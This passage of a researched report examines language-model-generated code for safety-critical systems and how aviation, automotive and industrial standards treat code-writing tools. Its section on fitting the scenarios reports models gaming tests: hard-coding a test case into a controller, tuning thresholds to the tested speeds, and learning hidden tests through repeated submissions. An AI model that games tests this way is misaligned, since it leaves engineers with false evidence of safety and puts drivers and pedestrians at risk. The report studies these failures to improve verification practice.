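| Wrong vehicle | The code assumes that the first vehicle in the list is the one in front | A scenario with other vehicles in the list |
| Division by zero | Both cars are travelling at the same speed | A scenario in which the speeds become equal |
| Bad threshold | The safe distance is too short, so the car changes lane too late | A sufficiently demanding scenario |

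The division by zero comes from the formula for time to collision, which divides the gap between the cars by the speed at which it is closing. When the cars travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero. Adaptive cruise control is designed to match the speed of the car ahead, so equal speeds are its intended result, although the researchers call this an edge case.

Wrong thresholds are less clearly a failure of the models, because the researchers deliberately left these numbers out of the prompts. Engineers normally take them from standards, regulations or their company's own data. Changing one number would have fixed some of GPT-4's failed controllers.

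*Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel and Zolfaghari, 2025), which used a published catalogue of vehicle signals, also reports interface errors. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Codex often produced invalid references and misused the interface. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o reached a correct solution, and only when the prompt included both the catalogue and a code skeleton.

### The Munich cruise control

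In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) also generated adaptive cruise control software, but in C++, which carmakers do use in vehicles. They chose Qwen2.5-Coder, which is small enough to run on their own computer, because car companies don't want to send confidential designs to an outside provider.

Each version had to pass four checks before it reached the simulator. The pipeline confirmed that the main function was where the rest of the system required it to be, compiled the code, checked it for breaches of coding rules, and ran unit tests, which call the function with chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. If a check failed, the model generated a new version.

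Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 iterations to pass all four checks. Unit tests took eight of these, the coding rules 4.3, and the other two checks two each, so getting the code to behave correctly was harder than getting it to compile or follow the rules.

In the CARLA driving simulator, all three resulting controllers kept about 10 metres behind the car in front, mostly between 8 and 12 metres. None exceeded the braking limit of 5 m/s².

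The 10-metre target is questionable because a controller could meet it and still follow too closely on a motorway. Kirchner and Knoll took their minimum distance from ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control, which requires the larger of a fixed clearance and a time gap multiplied by the car's speed. They then added 10 metres as a good compromise between safety and comfort. Ten metres is a gap of 0.72 seconds at 50 km/h and 0.3 seconds at 120 km/h, which is less than in the Swedish emergency scenarios. The paper reports distances and accelerations but not speeds, so readers can't tell whether the controllers kept the required time gap.

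### What a coding rule catches

C and C++ let programmers write code that compiles but behaves unexpectedly, or differently from one compiler to the next. The MISRA rules, which began in the car industry, ban or restrict many of these constructs. Static analysis tools can check code against most of the rules without running it.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for C++ code that implements common checksum algorithms. A checksum is a number calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect corrupted data. The prompt demanded code that was "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. A static analysis tool then counted the violations of the 2008 edition:

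| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Did it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | No, two errors |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations didn't build. With one program per chatbot, the ranking means little. The totals also exaggerate the number of separate mistakes. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data.

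The only violation in ChatGPT's checksum algorithms themselves was in this expression, which combines two 16-bit numbers:

`(sum2 << 8U) | sum1`

C++ converts `sum2` to a larger type before the `<<` operator shifts its bits eight places to the left, so the result may keep bits that a programmer expects the shift to discard. The rule requires the programmer to convert the result back to 16 bits immediately. ChatGPT made the correction when Umer quoted the rule to it. In this program, `sum2` never exceeds 254, so both versions produce the same checksum. The rule is still useful because a reviewer doesn't have to work that out each time.

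A coding rule can't tell whether the program does the right thing. Here are two versions of the emergency brake from the start:

- `if (timeToCollision < 1.0F) { demandFullBraking(); }`
- `if (timeToCollision > 1.0F) { demandFullBraking(); }`

They use the same constructs, so a checker will treat them alike. But the second brakes on a clear road and fails to brake just before a crash. A checker also can't determine whether a one-second threshold is right, or whether the sensors detect pedestrians.

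Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, found that counts of rule violations can mislead even as a measure of code quality. They compared 822 production functions written by engineers at the car parts supplier AUMOVIO with versions written by models, and scored both with simple pattern-matching checkers based on the company's priorities. For C code, every model did better than the engineers, whose functions averaged 2.45 coding violations, compared with 1.22 for the best model.

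The models inserted defensive checks throughout the code, such as testing whether a pointer is null before using it. Engineers often leave out such a check because another part of the program already guarantees the condition. The checker analyses only one function at a time, so it counts the missing check as a violation. The extra checks also take up memory and make the program's timing harder to analyse. In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers' code had the fewest coding violations.

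The study didn't compile the generated functions or test whether they met their requirements. Nine AUMOVIO developers tried the assistant for two weeks. One said that its code always followed the rules, and five said that it did most of the time.

MISRA violations can also come from code that the model didn't write. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), generated versions of one module failed the MISRA check. The reference implementation also failed when the checker included the header files, although the module itself had no violations.

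### Current coding agents

The newer experiments use agents, mostly to write firmware (the software inside small devices). An earlier system, LLM4PLC, did something similar for industrial controllers in 2024. Zinovyeva and colleagues report that LLM4PLC raised the share of successful programs from 47% to 72% by combining extra training with repeated checking.

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 598 firmware tasks. Its simulator runs the same compiled program that an engineer would load onto the real chip and connects it to simulated sensors, buttons and networks. Hidden tests then check what the hardware does. With feedback only from the compiler, 99.7% of the agents' programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed the hidden tests.

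Letting the agents run their programs and read the printed output hardly helped, because the simulated surroundings never changed. In one task, an agent set a light sensor to the wrong mode, so its ultraviolet reading was always zero. A working sensor would also read zero indoors, so the agent concluded that its code worked. A faulty automatic brake would likewise appear to work if tested only on an empty road. When the agent could change the simulated light level, it found the fault and fixed it. When agents could change the simulated surroundings, the overall pass rate rose to 89.1%. On a sample of programs, the simulator's results matched tests on physical hardware 98.3% of the time.

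The tasks in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) are closer to safety engineering. In one, the agent writes a controller for a pressure vessel. The controller must keep the vent open until the pressure and door sensors have both given valid readings, and it must release the pressure if the door opens. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs across five such tasks. Its only failure was on the hardest task, a filter tank that has to go through several stages and recover from disturbances.

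The researchers ran seven models under four conditions, and the totals say a lot about testing:

| What the agent could use | Successful runs, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, without tools for testing it | 37 |
| Its own tests and a simulator, then one submission | 39 |
| The same, plus pass or fail from the hidden tests and further submissions | 48 |
| The same, plus detailed reports from the hidden tests | 56 |

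Testing their own work helped the agents very little. One reason is that faulty code can pass incomplete tests. An agent might test a pump controller at high and low water levels but forget the range in between, where the pump has to stay on or off as it was. The gains in the last two rows are partly real, but the grading inflated them because the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to judge whether the repairs had succeeded.

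Current agents would probably do much better than GPT-4 on the evasive manoeuvre, although none of these experiments tested this. Even if a controller passes every test, it is unclear how much that proves.

### What failure-free testing can support

Suppose the emergency brake's software fails in a fraction *p* of the situations where it has to act, which engineers call demands. The chance that it handles *n* independent demands without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure fraction of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, the team needs enough tests that such poor software would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

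(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The 3 appears because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. If software runs continuously and fails at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of *T* hours without a failure is e^(−*rT*), and the same reasoning gives *T* ≈ 3/*r*.

| Failure level to rule out | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 299 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | About 30,000 demands |
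| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

The last row is the level that aviation authorities expect for failures that could destroy an airliner. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take more than eight years to accumulate that many hours, and the manufacturer would have updated the software long before then.

The second row is within reach of a simulator. The Swedish loop generated two controllers and ran both through all seven scenarios in less than three minutes. At that speed, 30,000 runs would take four or five days. But the formula has conditions that are harder to meet than the number of runs:

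- The tests must resemble real use, with the same mix of speeds, weather and other drivers. Nobody knows that mix exactly.
- The tests must be independent. Repeating a scenario in a simulator that always gives the same result 30,000 times counts as one test.
- The team must recognise every failure, which requires a correct definition of failure.
- If a failure does occur, 30,000 runs are no longer enough. With one failure, the team would need about 47,000 runs to support the same claim.

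The researchers picked difficult situations for the seven evasive scenarios instead of sampling real emergencies at random. This makes the scenarios better at finding faults, but it means the formula doesn't apply to them. Even if they had been a random sample, passing all seven would rule out only a failure fraction above about 35%.

Safety engineers rarely rely on testing alone. The other evidence in a safety case can justify more confidence than the test count would by itself, and how much more depends on how well that evidence applies to the program.

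### Why new code starts from zero

The fraction *p* applies to one program in one kind of use. If a model rewrites the brake's code after 30,000 clean runs, the new program has its own *p*, and the earlier runs didn't measure it. This is true even if the prompt was the same, because a model can write a different program each time.

The same strict rule applies when a person changes the code. But an engineer who alters one threshold leaves the rest of the code unchanged, so a reviewer can compare the versions and argue that most of the old evidence still holds. A regenerated controller may share only its function name with the previous version. Six of the Swedish repairs produced controllers that crashed or wouldn't run, which is a good reason not to assume a new version is at least as good as the old one.

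A team could ask the model for a small change and then check that it changed nothing else. The team could then still argue for keeping some of the old evidence. But it would have to maintain the first version as a product, and it would lose some of the speed that makes regenerating the code attractive.

If 90% of a model's previous controllers have passed their tests, the next one will probably pass too, but the team can't use that record to estimate how often the new controller will fail on the road.

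### Fitting the scenarios

A loop that generates many versions can also find one that passes by luck. Suppose every version has a serious fault, and each of the seven scenarios has an independent 50% chance of revealing it. A single version then has a 1 in 128 chance of passing them all. If the loop produces 40 versions, as it did for the evasive manoeuvre, the chance that at least one passes is 27%. An engineer who sees only the version that passed won't know that the loop generated 39 others.

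Repairs add to the problem because they use information about the scenarios. The correction prompt in the Swedish study described the scenarios, and the repaired controller was then tested on the same seven. The requirement is to avoid collisions at any speed, but a model could pass the tests by adjusting a threshold until it works at 40, 80 and 120 km/h, even without writing code that recognises the scenarios. In the companion study, DeepSeek-r1 wrote a test case into its controller six times, but it had presumably made the test case up, because the prompts there didn't describe the scenarios.

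Some test designs make it harder for a model to fit its code to the test scenarios. Kirchner and Knoll told the model that a unit test had failed but not how, and varied the behaviour of the car in front at random. García-Carrasco and colleagues kept the final tests hidden. Hidden tests become less effective with repeated use, however, because an agent learns a little about them each time it resubmits and finds out whether it passed. After enough attempts, it can fit its code to those tests too.

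A team can deal with this by reserving some scenarios for a single final test, and replacing them if the code fails and goes back for repair. It should also record how many versions the loop tried. But neither the reserved scenarios nor the ones used in the loop will cover a situation that the hazard analysis missed, such as a driver who steers left just as the code triggers a lane change.

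## What the standards demand of a tool that writes code

Compilers wrote safety-critical code before language models did. A compiler turns the brake's C source into machine instructions, which almost nobody reads. If the compiler has a bug, the car could brake late even though every line the engineers reviewed is correct. Safety standards therefore have rules for development tools, and these rules determine how much checking a language model's code needs.

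The schemes differ in detail, but all require qualification when a tool's errors could reach the product unnoticed. Qualification means showing that engineers can trust a tool enough to use its output without checking all of it. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) distinguishes tools that can introduce a defect, such as a compiler, from tools that can fail to detect one, such as a MISRA checker. The amount of qualification needed also depends on how a team uses the tool. A compiler needs less qualification or none if engineers check its output by hand, while a MISRA checker needs more if they drop some tests because it found no violations.

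The aviation software standard DO-178C requires a qualified tool to provide "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" it replaces, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

### Aircraft: three criteria and five levels

Under DO-178C, a team must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies the output. The team then combines one of three criteria with the software level to get a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives a plain summary of the criteria:

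| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: The output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: The tool could miss an error, and the team also uses its results to drop or reduce other processes | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: The tool could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

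The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) gives the same levels in a table for converting tool approvals from the previous edition.

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on how the team uses it. Suppose a static analyser searches the code for divisions by zero. It falls under criterion 3 if it only replaces an engineer's search for them, and under criterion 2 if the team also cancels some tests because the analyser found nothing.

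The companion standard DO-330 sets out the work required for each level. In *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, Pothon (2013) describes code generators as the main and perhaps only example of criterion 1, and says that qualifying one takes about as much effort as developing the aircraft software itself. A language model that wrote flight control code would also fall under criterion 1 if nobody verified the code.

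### Cars: impact and detection

Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a different scheme. For each use of a tool, the team first determines the tool impact (TI). It is TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The team then rates tool error detection (TD), its confidence that something in the process will prevent or catch the tool's errors. The two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

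| Tool impact | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: low or unknown confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For a TCL3 tool used at the two strictest integrity levels, ASIL C and D, the standard highly recommends validating the tool with tests or developing it under a safety standard. It recommends less strongly relying on confidence from past use or evaluating the tool's development process.

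The names are easy to misread. TCL1 is the level at which the project needs the least confidence in the tool, because other measures would catch its errors. Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, paraphrases it as "don't trust the tool". LDRA's *Beyond TÜV* presents aviation's three criteria and the three confidence levels as equivalents, which is misleading because Criterion 1 covers the tools that can do the most damage, while TCL1 is the least demanding level.

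### The brake function in the car scheme

If a language model writes the code for the emergency brake, which is rated ASIL C, it can introduce errors, so its tool impact is TI2. Its tool confidence level then depends on how likely those errors are to be detected.

Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, describe a way to work this out. The team lists the potential errors for each use of the tool. It then assigns each one a check, which finds the error afterwards, or a restriction, which prevents it. The error with the weakest protection determines the level. Here are four potential errors in the brake code:

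| Potential error | With a full independent check | With only a static analyser and tests by the same model |
|---|---|---|
| The code treats "obstacle" as "vehicle" | A tester reads the requirement afresh and includes a pedestrian | The tests may contain only vehicles |
| The code brakes above one second instead of below | The first test fails | The first test probably fails |
| The code divides by zero when the speeds are equal | The analyser or a test finds it | The analyser finds it |
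| The code has an extra condition that switches the brake off | A reviewer finds a line that no requirement calls for | Perhaps no test triggers the condition |

With the independent check, the team can argue for TD1 on every row, which puts the model at TCL1, where it needs no qualification. If the team relies on the model's own tests instead, it has no dependable protection against the first and last errors. The model may well write a good test for pedestrians, but TD3 also covers unknown confidence in a check, so the team would have to show that such tests reliably catch the model's mistakes. Without that evidence, the model is at TCL3 and the team has to qualify it.

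Slotosch and colleagues warn that even tools from different companies may share a common cause of failure, because they may contain the same bought-in component. When one model writes both the code and the tests, the whole model is a common cause. The simplest remedy is to have an engineer who hasn't seen the code write the tests.

They also applied their method to a real set of 37 tools for developing automotive software. Eleven tools would have needed qualification under the existing process, but after the team added some checks, only one did. Most of the new checks took little effort, such as inspecting a log of the calls to the compiler. A team using a language model is unlikely to find checks this easy, because no log shows whether the code meets the intent of the requirement.

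In aviation, checking a tool's output in full can remove the need to qualify it. If the tool does need qualification, its qualification level normally depends only on the criterion and the software level, so adding checks doesn't lower it. DO-330's supporting material does discuss reducing the level when other activities would probably catch the same errors, but the team has to agree any reduction with the certification authority.

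### Industrial systems, railways and medical devices

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial systems, sorts development tools into three classes:

- **T1:** The tool's output can't contribute to the running program. A text editor is an example.
- **T2:** The tool supports testing or verification. It can miss a fault but can't create one in the program.
- **T3:** The tool's output contributes to the running program, directly or indirectly. A compiler is an example.

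A model that writes the brake's code is a T3 tool, and one that only writes tests is a T2 tool. If there is no evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification, IEC 61508 requires effective measures to control the product failures that the tool's faults could cause. Slotosch and colleagues are therefore slightly too strict when they say that a team can't avoid qualifying a T3 tool.

The team largely decides what counts as effective. LDRA complains that the standard's clause on tool failures demands "appropriate mitigation measures" without detailing them, and that IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, calls for objective evidence without specifying it. LDRA has a commercial interest in this gap because it sells test tools and qualification packages, but the wording does leave a medical device company to make its own case for using a language model.

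According to Bagnara, when a tool replaces manual work, the European railway standard EN 50128 lets the team show the integrity of the output through the same steps as if a person had produced it. A railway company could apply this to a language model without any new rule.

### How a team qualifies a compiler

The procedure for a C compiler is roughly the following:

1. **Define correct behaviour.** The ISO standard for C defines what each construct in the language means. The team adds its own requirements for the tool, which DO-330 calls tool operational requirements.
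2. **Fix the version, settings and environment.** The 1999 edition of the C standard leaves 112 behaviours for each compiler to define, such as details of how it represents numbers. Changing a single setting can therefore change what a program does.
3. **Test the compiler.** A good test suite contains tens of thousands of programs based on the language standard. The team runs it in its own environment with the settings it will use in production.
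4. **Deal with known faults.** The team records how it will avoid or detect each one.
5. **Get an independent review.** If the compiler or its environment changes later, the team works out which steps to repeat.

Testing the brake's source code thoroughly doesn't replace this work. Bagnara shows that unit tests with 100% coverage of the source, by a strict measure used for critical software, may cover only 50 to 80% of the compiled program. A compiler optimising code for speed can add branches the programmer never wrote.

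Conventional code generators, which turn a precise design diagram into source code by fixed rules, go through a similar procedure. In aviation, a team with a qualified generator can skip most of the usual checks on the source code but must still analyse the program's running time and memory use. Pothon sums up the benefit as "What is in the model is in the code", where "model" means the diagram. If the diagram says to brake only for vehicles, even a perfect generator will produce code that doesn't brake for pedestrians.

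### Which steps a language model breaks

**Fixed version.** Under DO-330, a team can reuse a tool's qualification without further work only if the version, requirements and environment stay the same. A provider can update a hosted model without the customer's agreement. A company can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, as the Munich team did with Qwen, and keeping a copy. But the best open models are some months behind the best commercial ones, and newer versions of both appear quickly.

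**Repeatable behaviour.** The same prompt can produce different code each time. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, Carella and Mata, 2025) uses STPA to analyse the risks of using models in safety engineering, and argues that their unpredictability calls for careful human oversight. A team can remove most of the variation by turning off the random choice of tokens and controlling the software and hardware. This is of limited help because engineers rarely need the same function twice, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can lead to a different program.

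**Stated requirements.** A code generator's requirements specify the correct code for every symbol in a design diagram. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for a language model prompt such as "write an emergency brake". The team could require the model to "produce code that does what the prompt means", but testers would then have to decide what each prompt means.

A compiler accepts an unlimited number of programs, but they all consist of a limited set of constructs, so testers can cover each construct and many of the combinations. English has no comparable set. A language model may handle "when the time to collision falls below one second" correctly but reverse the meaning of "unless more than one second remains".

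Careful engineering can largely solve the version and repeatability problems, but the team has to change the task to solve the other two. If, for example, the model only copies thresholds from a table into a fixed template, the team can state exactly what correct output is and test every kind of input. But a short conventional script could do the same job and would be much easier to qualify. Language models are worth using for open-ended tasks, which are the hardest to qualify them for.

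### Leaving the model unqualified

The usual conclusion is that the model stays unqualified and the team verifies everything it writes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a similar position in a 2026 discussion paper for other aviation authorities, writing that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". EASA added that if a safety-related activity relies on output that nobody has verified in this way, the team should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

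Aviation teams usually leave their compilers unqualified because they test the compiled program itself. This is a good precedent for the usual conclusion that a tool that writes code can go unqualified if its output is checked. That conclusion is sound, and language models don't need an exception to it, but it leaves several problems.

The checks in the standards assume a human author. A programmer who is given a speed limit in m/s², a unit of acceleration, will probably ask about it, whereas GPT-4 may have silently worked around that mistake in the braking function. According to Pothon, DO-178C relies on multiple verification filters to catch errors. The programmer's own doubts are a further filter that no list of required checks includes. If a model writes the code and the team follows the same formal steps as before, the code gets less checking overall.

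What must be checked also depends on the integrity level. DO-178C requires source code reviews at levels A to C but not at level D, where the team mainly tests the software against its high-level requirements. A team could therefore follow the standard at level D without anyone reading the generated code. This may be acceptable, since level D failures have minor consequences, but the committee that wrote the rule in 2011 was thinking of code that a programmer had at least read while writing it.

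Fully checking the output can also use up the time the model saved. Validas points out that achieving TCL1 through manual code review can cost more than qualifying the tool. Whether reviewers can keep up with generated code, and how many errors they find, is a separate question.

The conclusion is weakest for hazard analyses, where checking every row doesn't reveal a missing hazard. Thomas and Wagner account for such differences when they classify uses of language models by how autonomously the model acts, how much its output affects, and how observable the artifact is, which presumably means how easily people can see what is wrong with it. Observability may matter more than whether the output is code or text. A wrong number in a licensing document is easy to see with the source next to it, while an unnecessary condition in a long program may not be.

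### Explaining the generator and justifying the product

The standards mostly require reasons why the product is acceptable. A programmer's code is accepted for use in a car because it meets its requirements and passes its reviews and tests, even though nobody can explain what happened in her brain when she wrote it. One objection to generated code is that the model's process is similarly unexplained, but a team can still show that the code meets its requirements and passes the same kinds of reviews and tests.

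The FAA explains in its July 2024 AI roadmap that engineers can normally trace an aircraft's requirements down to the details of the design. A neural network that runs inside the product breaks those links, because no requirement corresponds to a particular weight. But when a language model writes C code, a reviewer can trace each line to a requirement or find that there isn't one.

Still, a design choice is harder to reassess when no author can give the reasons for it. Suppose the generated brake software ignores an obstacle until the radar has detected it in three consecutive scans. The requirement doesn't mention this, but the code passes every test. If the company later buys a radar that scans twice as fast, three scans will take half as long, and false echoes that the software used to filter out might trigger the brake. An engineer who had chosen the number could say whether she picked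 it to filter out echoes from bridges and how long those echoes last. A model might have produced the number only because it is common in published code.

The model's explanation for a number in its code may not be the real cause of that number, but it can still be useful. If the explanation is that three scans filter out echoes from bridges, an engineer can check this against radar recordings. If the recordings confirm it, the explanation justifies the number, whatever happened inside the model. She then has to write the justification down, because the next engineer will have no one to ask.

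The aviation standard DO-178C already has a category for such choices. A requirement that doesn't trace to a higher-level one is a "derived requirement", and engineers have to assess its effect on safety. A team could treat every unexplained constant and condition in generated code the same way. The reviewer would have to do this work instead of the author, and would first have to notice the choices. With generated code, the team may have to work out the reasons from scratch every time. Many teams already maintain code that nobody can explain, because its human authors forgot their reasons or left the company, but those authors had reasons they could have written down.

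### What regulators and standards bodies have said

In its roadmap, the FAA is cautious about the present and fairly optimistic about the future. Existing rules don't specifically cover AI as a development tool, but the agency considers them general enough to apply to it. Companies are responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created", so a company is still responsible for a faulty test report if a model wrote it.

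The FAA gives high priority to research on language models for software development, testing and requirements traceability. It thinks models trained on the industry's standards might do these tasks with more assurance than people working by hand, although they may also invent material or fail to meet some criteria. In the longer term, it hopes a model could read everything about an aircraft's design and find gaps in the safety reports, a task no single person can do.

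The roadmap also announced a policy statement telling applicants to disclose early any plans to use AI in their systems or in writing documents. A memo was to list points for the FAA and applicants to discuss. The FAA scheduled drafts of both for late 2024, but neither seems to have been published.

In Europe, EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period ended in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to the comments as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Much of this rulemaking concerns AI that assists pilots or other staff. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists engineering tools as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027, under the name "Trustworthy AI tools". EASA's discussion paper is the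 clearest statement from either agency on when an AI tool needs qualification, though it isn't a regulation.

For cars and industrial systems, the most relevant document is ISO 22440, a standard on functional safety and AI that is still a draft. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists an appendix in the draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ISO's 2024 technical report already has separate categories for AI used in development. According to Validas, one covers AI that makes automated decisions affecting the code or tests, and a less critical one covers AI that only assists engineers. Validas says teams can use the existing tool rules in ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 for both.

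ELISA's slides also list ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American aviation standard planned for the end of 2026. The FAA's roadmap describes the committees' work as a standard for the safety of learned AI, so the standard may not help much with a model that writes ordinary code.

### New routes or none

One argument for a new qualification route is that a company could classify its model as untrusted and still come to rely on it. If reviewers find nothing wrong in hundreds of generated functions, they will probably start reading faster, and the company will then depend on a model whose reliability it has not tested. A qualification route would at least make the company measure the error rate and state which tasks the measurement covers.

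DO-178C's aim also allows such a route, because the standard compares the tool with the process it replaces, and people make mistakes in that process too. A company could have engineers and a model implement the same new requirements, then have independent reviewers count the errors in both implementations. If the model made fewer serious errors, it would be strange to ignore the result.

That result is hard to turn into permission to skip checks. As with the generated controllers, a good record on earlier functions doesn't show that the next one is correct. Even if the model does better on average, it may still make errors that no engineer would, such as the boric acid system in the gas-cooled reactor. By the time the company finishes measuring, it may also want to use a newer model.

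DO-330 already has a more gradual route for tools that only look for errors. At TQL-5, the least demanding level, a team can qualify a tool without any data from its developer. Pothon describes how the team could then keep records of the tool in use. If these show that another verification activity never finds anything, the team can propose to drop that activity and use the records to help qualify the tool at TQL-4. A model that only searches code for faults could in principle follow this route, if the team can write testable requirements for the search and keep the model's version fixed. A model that writes the code can't start at TQL-5, because criterion 1 applies to it.

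The case against any new route is that a language model fits the existing rules without special treatment, because those rules depend on what a tool's errors can do and who would catch them, not on how the tool works inside. A new label would also be open to misuse. Bagnara says nobody can certify a tool in general, because qualification applies to a particular use in a particular environment, and he calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax. Calling a language model "qualified" would be an even better sales pitch, and managers under pressure to deliver might take the label as a reason to cut reviews.

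On current evidence, the case against qualifying the model is stronger for models that write code, and the effort would be better spent on the checks. DO-330's supporting material discusses using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. The team has to show that the qualified tool covers all the necessary objectives, that it runs with the right settings, that a single error can't affect both tools, and that the unqualified tool can't interfere with it. The checker can be far simpler than the model and stay the same when the model changes. A proof checker is a good candidate because it applies fixed logical rules and doesn't depend on how the model found the proof.

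Regulators need to clarify what "independently verified" means. EASA's phrase clearly covers tests written by engineers who haven't seen the code. It is less clear whether it covers tests from a second model by the same company, or tests by an engineer who used the first model to draft them. In the car scheme, the answer can determine whether the model is rated TCL1 or TCL3, so two assessors could review the same brake software and disagree on whether the team has to qualify the model at all.

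## Generated code with machine-checked proofs

A test shows what the brake's software did in one situation, while a proof can cover every situation at once. Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a program meets a precise specification. With a language model, it works roughly like this:

1. An engineer writes or approves the specification.
2. The model writes the code, along with a proof that the code meets the specification.
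3. A proof checker goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.
4. If the checker rejects the proof, the model gets the error message and tries again.

Engineers have to trust the specification and the proof checker, which can be a small program. They don't have to explain or trust the language model, or read the proof, because the checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who or what wrote it.

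Writing machine-checked proofs used to take so much expert time that few companies tried. Models are now very good at it. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

Proof tools come in two main kinds. Dafny, Verus and SPARK turn the code and its specification into logical formulas for an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver can't complete the proof. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle check proofs that someone has written out step by step, which takes more writing but means trusting less software.

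### Java checked through formal models

Companies that build safety-critical systems rarely program in Dafny or Lean. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore built FORGE, in which the model writes ordinary Java and other software derives formal models from it. FORGE has seven phases:

1. Engineers write numbered requirements.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the Java in stages, from the overall architecture down to the controller. FORGE checks that the code compiles, that every requirement has some matching code, and that the code uses only permitted constructs.
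3. FORGE parses the Java into a structured model.
4. From that it extracts a state machine, which consists of the controller's modes and the conditions for switching between them.
5. It generates three formal descriptions, one for each verification tool.
6. Dafny checks each mode change against a contract. FDR4 checks that the machine can't get stuck or loop forever on internal events. Isabelle checks for a stricter kind of deadlock and for properties that must always hold. An audit then rejects any result where there was nothing to prove.
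7. FORGE turns each failure into a correction instruction, and the model revises the code.

The extraction recognises only certain code structures, so only a narrow range of Java is permitted. For example, the controller has to be a single nested if-else statement, where the outer branches check the current mode and the inner branches cover the possible mode changes in order of priority.

Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on three published robot designs:

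| System | Requirements | Lines of Java | Runs verified with feedback | Runs verified on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ground robot | 23 | 221 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Robot that searches for chemical leaks | 81 | 618 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

All 15 successful runs took two or three rounds. In another 15 runs, the researchers hid the results of phase 6 and let the model stop once everything else passed. All 15 of those programs failed at least one verification tool, so the earlier successes depended on the proof feedback, not just on repeated attempts.

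The first attempts were less dangerous than the result of 0 out of 30 suggests. All ten programs for the chemical robot failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word. Isabelle also rejected a final mode in which the chemical robot does nothing. The researchers call that behaviour benign, but the model still had to add an idle step to pass the check.

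A more serious limitation is that FORGE derives its formal descriptions from the Java code, not from the requirements. If the language model wrote code that made the underwater vehicle take evasive action only when the nearest obstacle is far away, the contract would probably contain the same mistake, and the proof would still succeed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements check finds missing code but not incorrect code. FORGE mainly shows that a controller is consistent with itself and can't get stuck, which is useful but doesn't prove that the controller meets its 51 requirements.

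Yan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on FORGE, start from the requirements instead. An engineer rewrites each requirement in a restricted form of English, and fixed templates turn it into a logical assertion. Tools then check the assertion against a state machine and automatically add the result to the safety case. This check would catch a reversed comparison in the state machine, because the assertion comes from a separate source. Combining the two methods would fix much of FORGE's weakness, but engineers would have to rewrite the requirements.

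### Writing in a language built for proof

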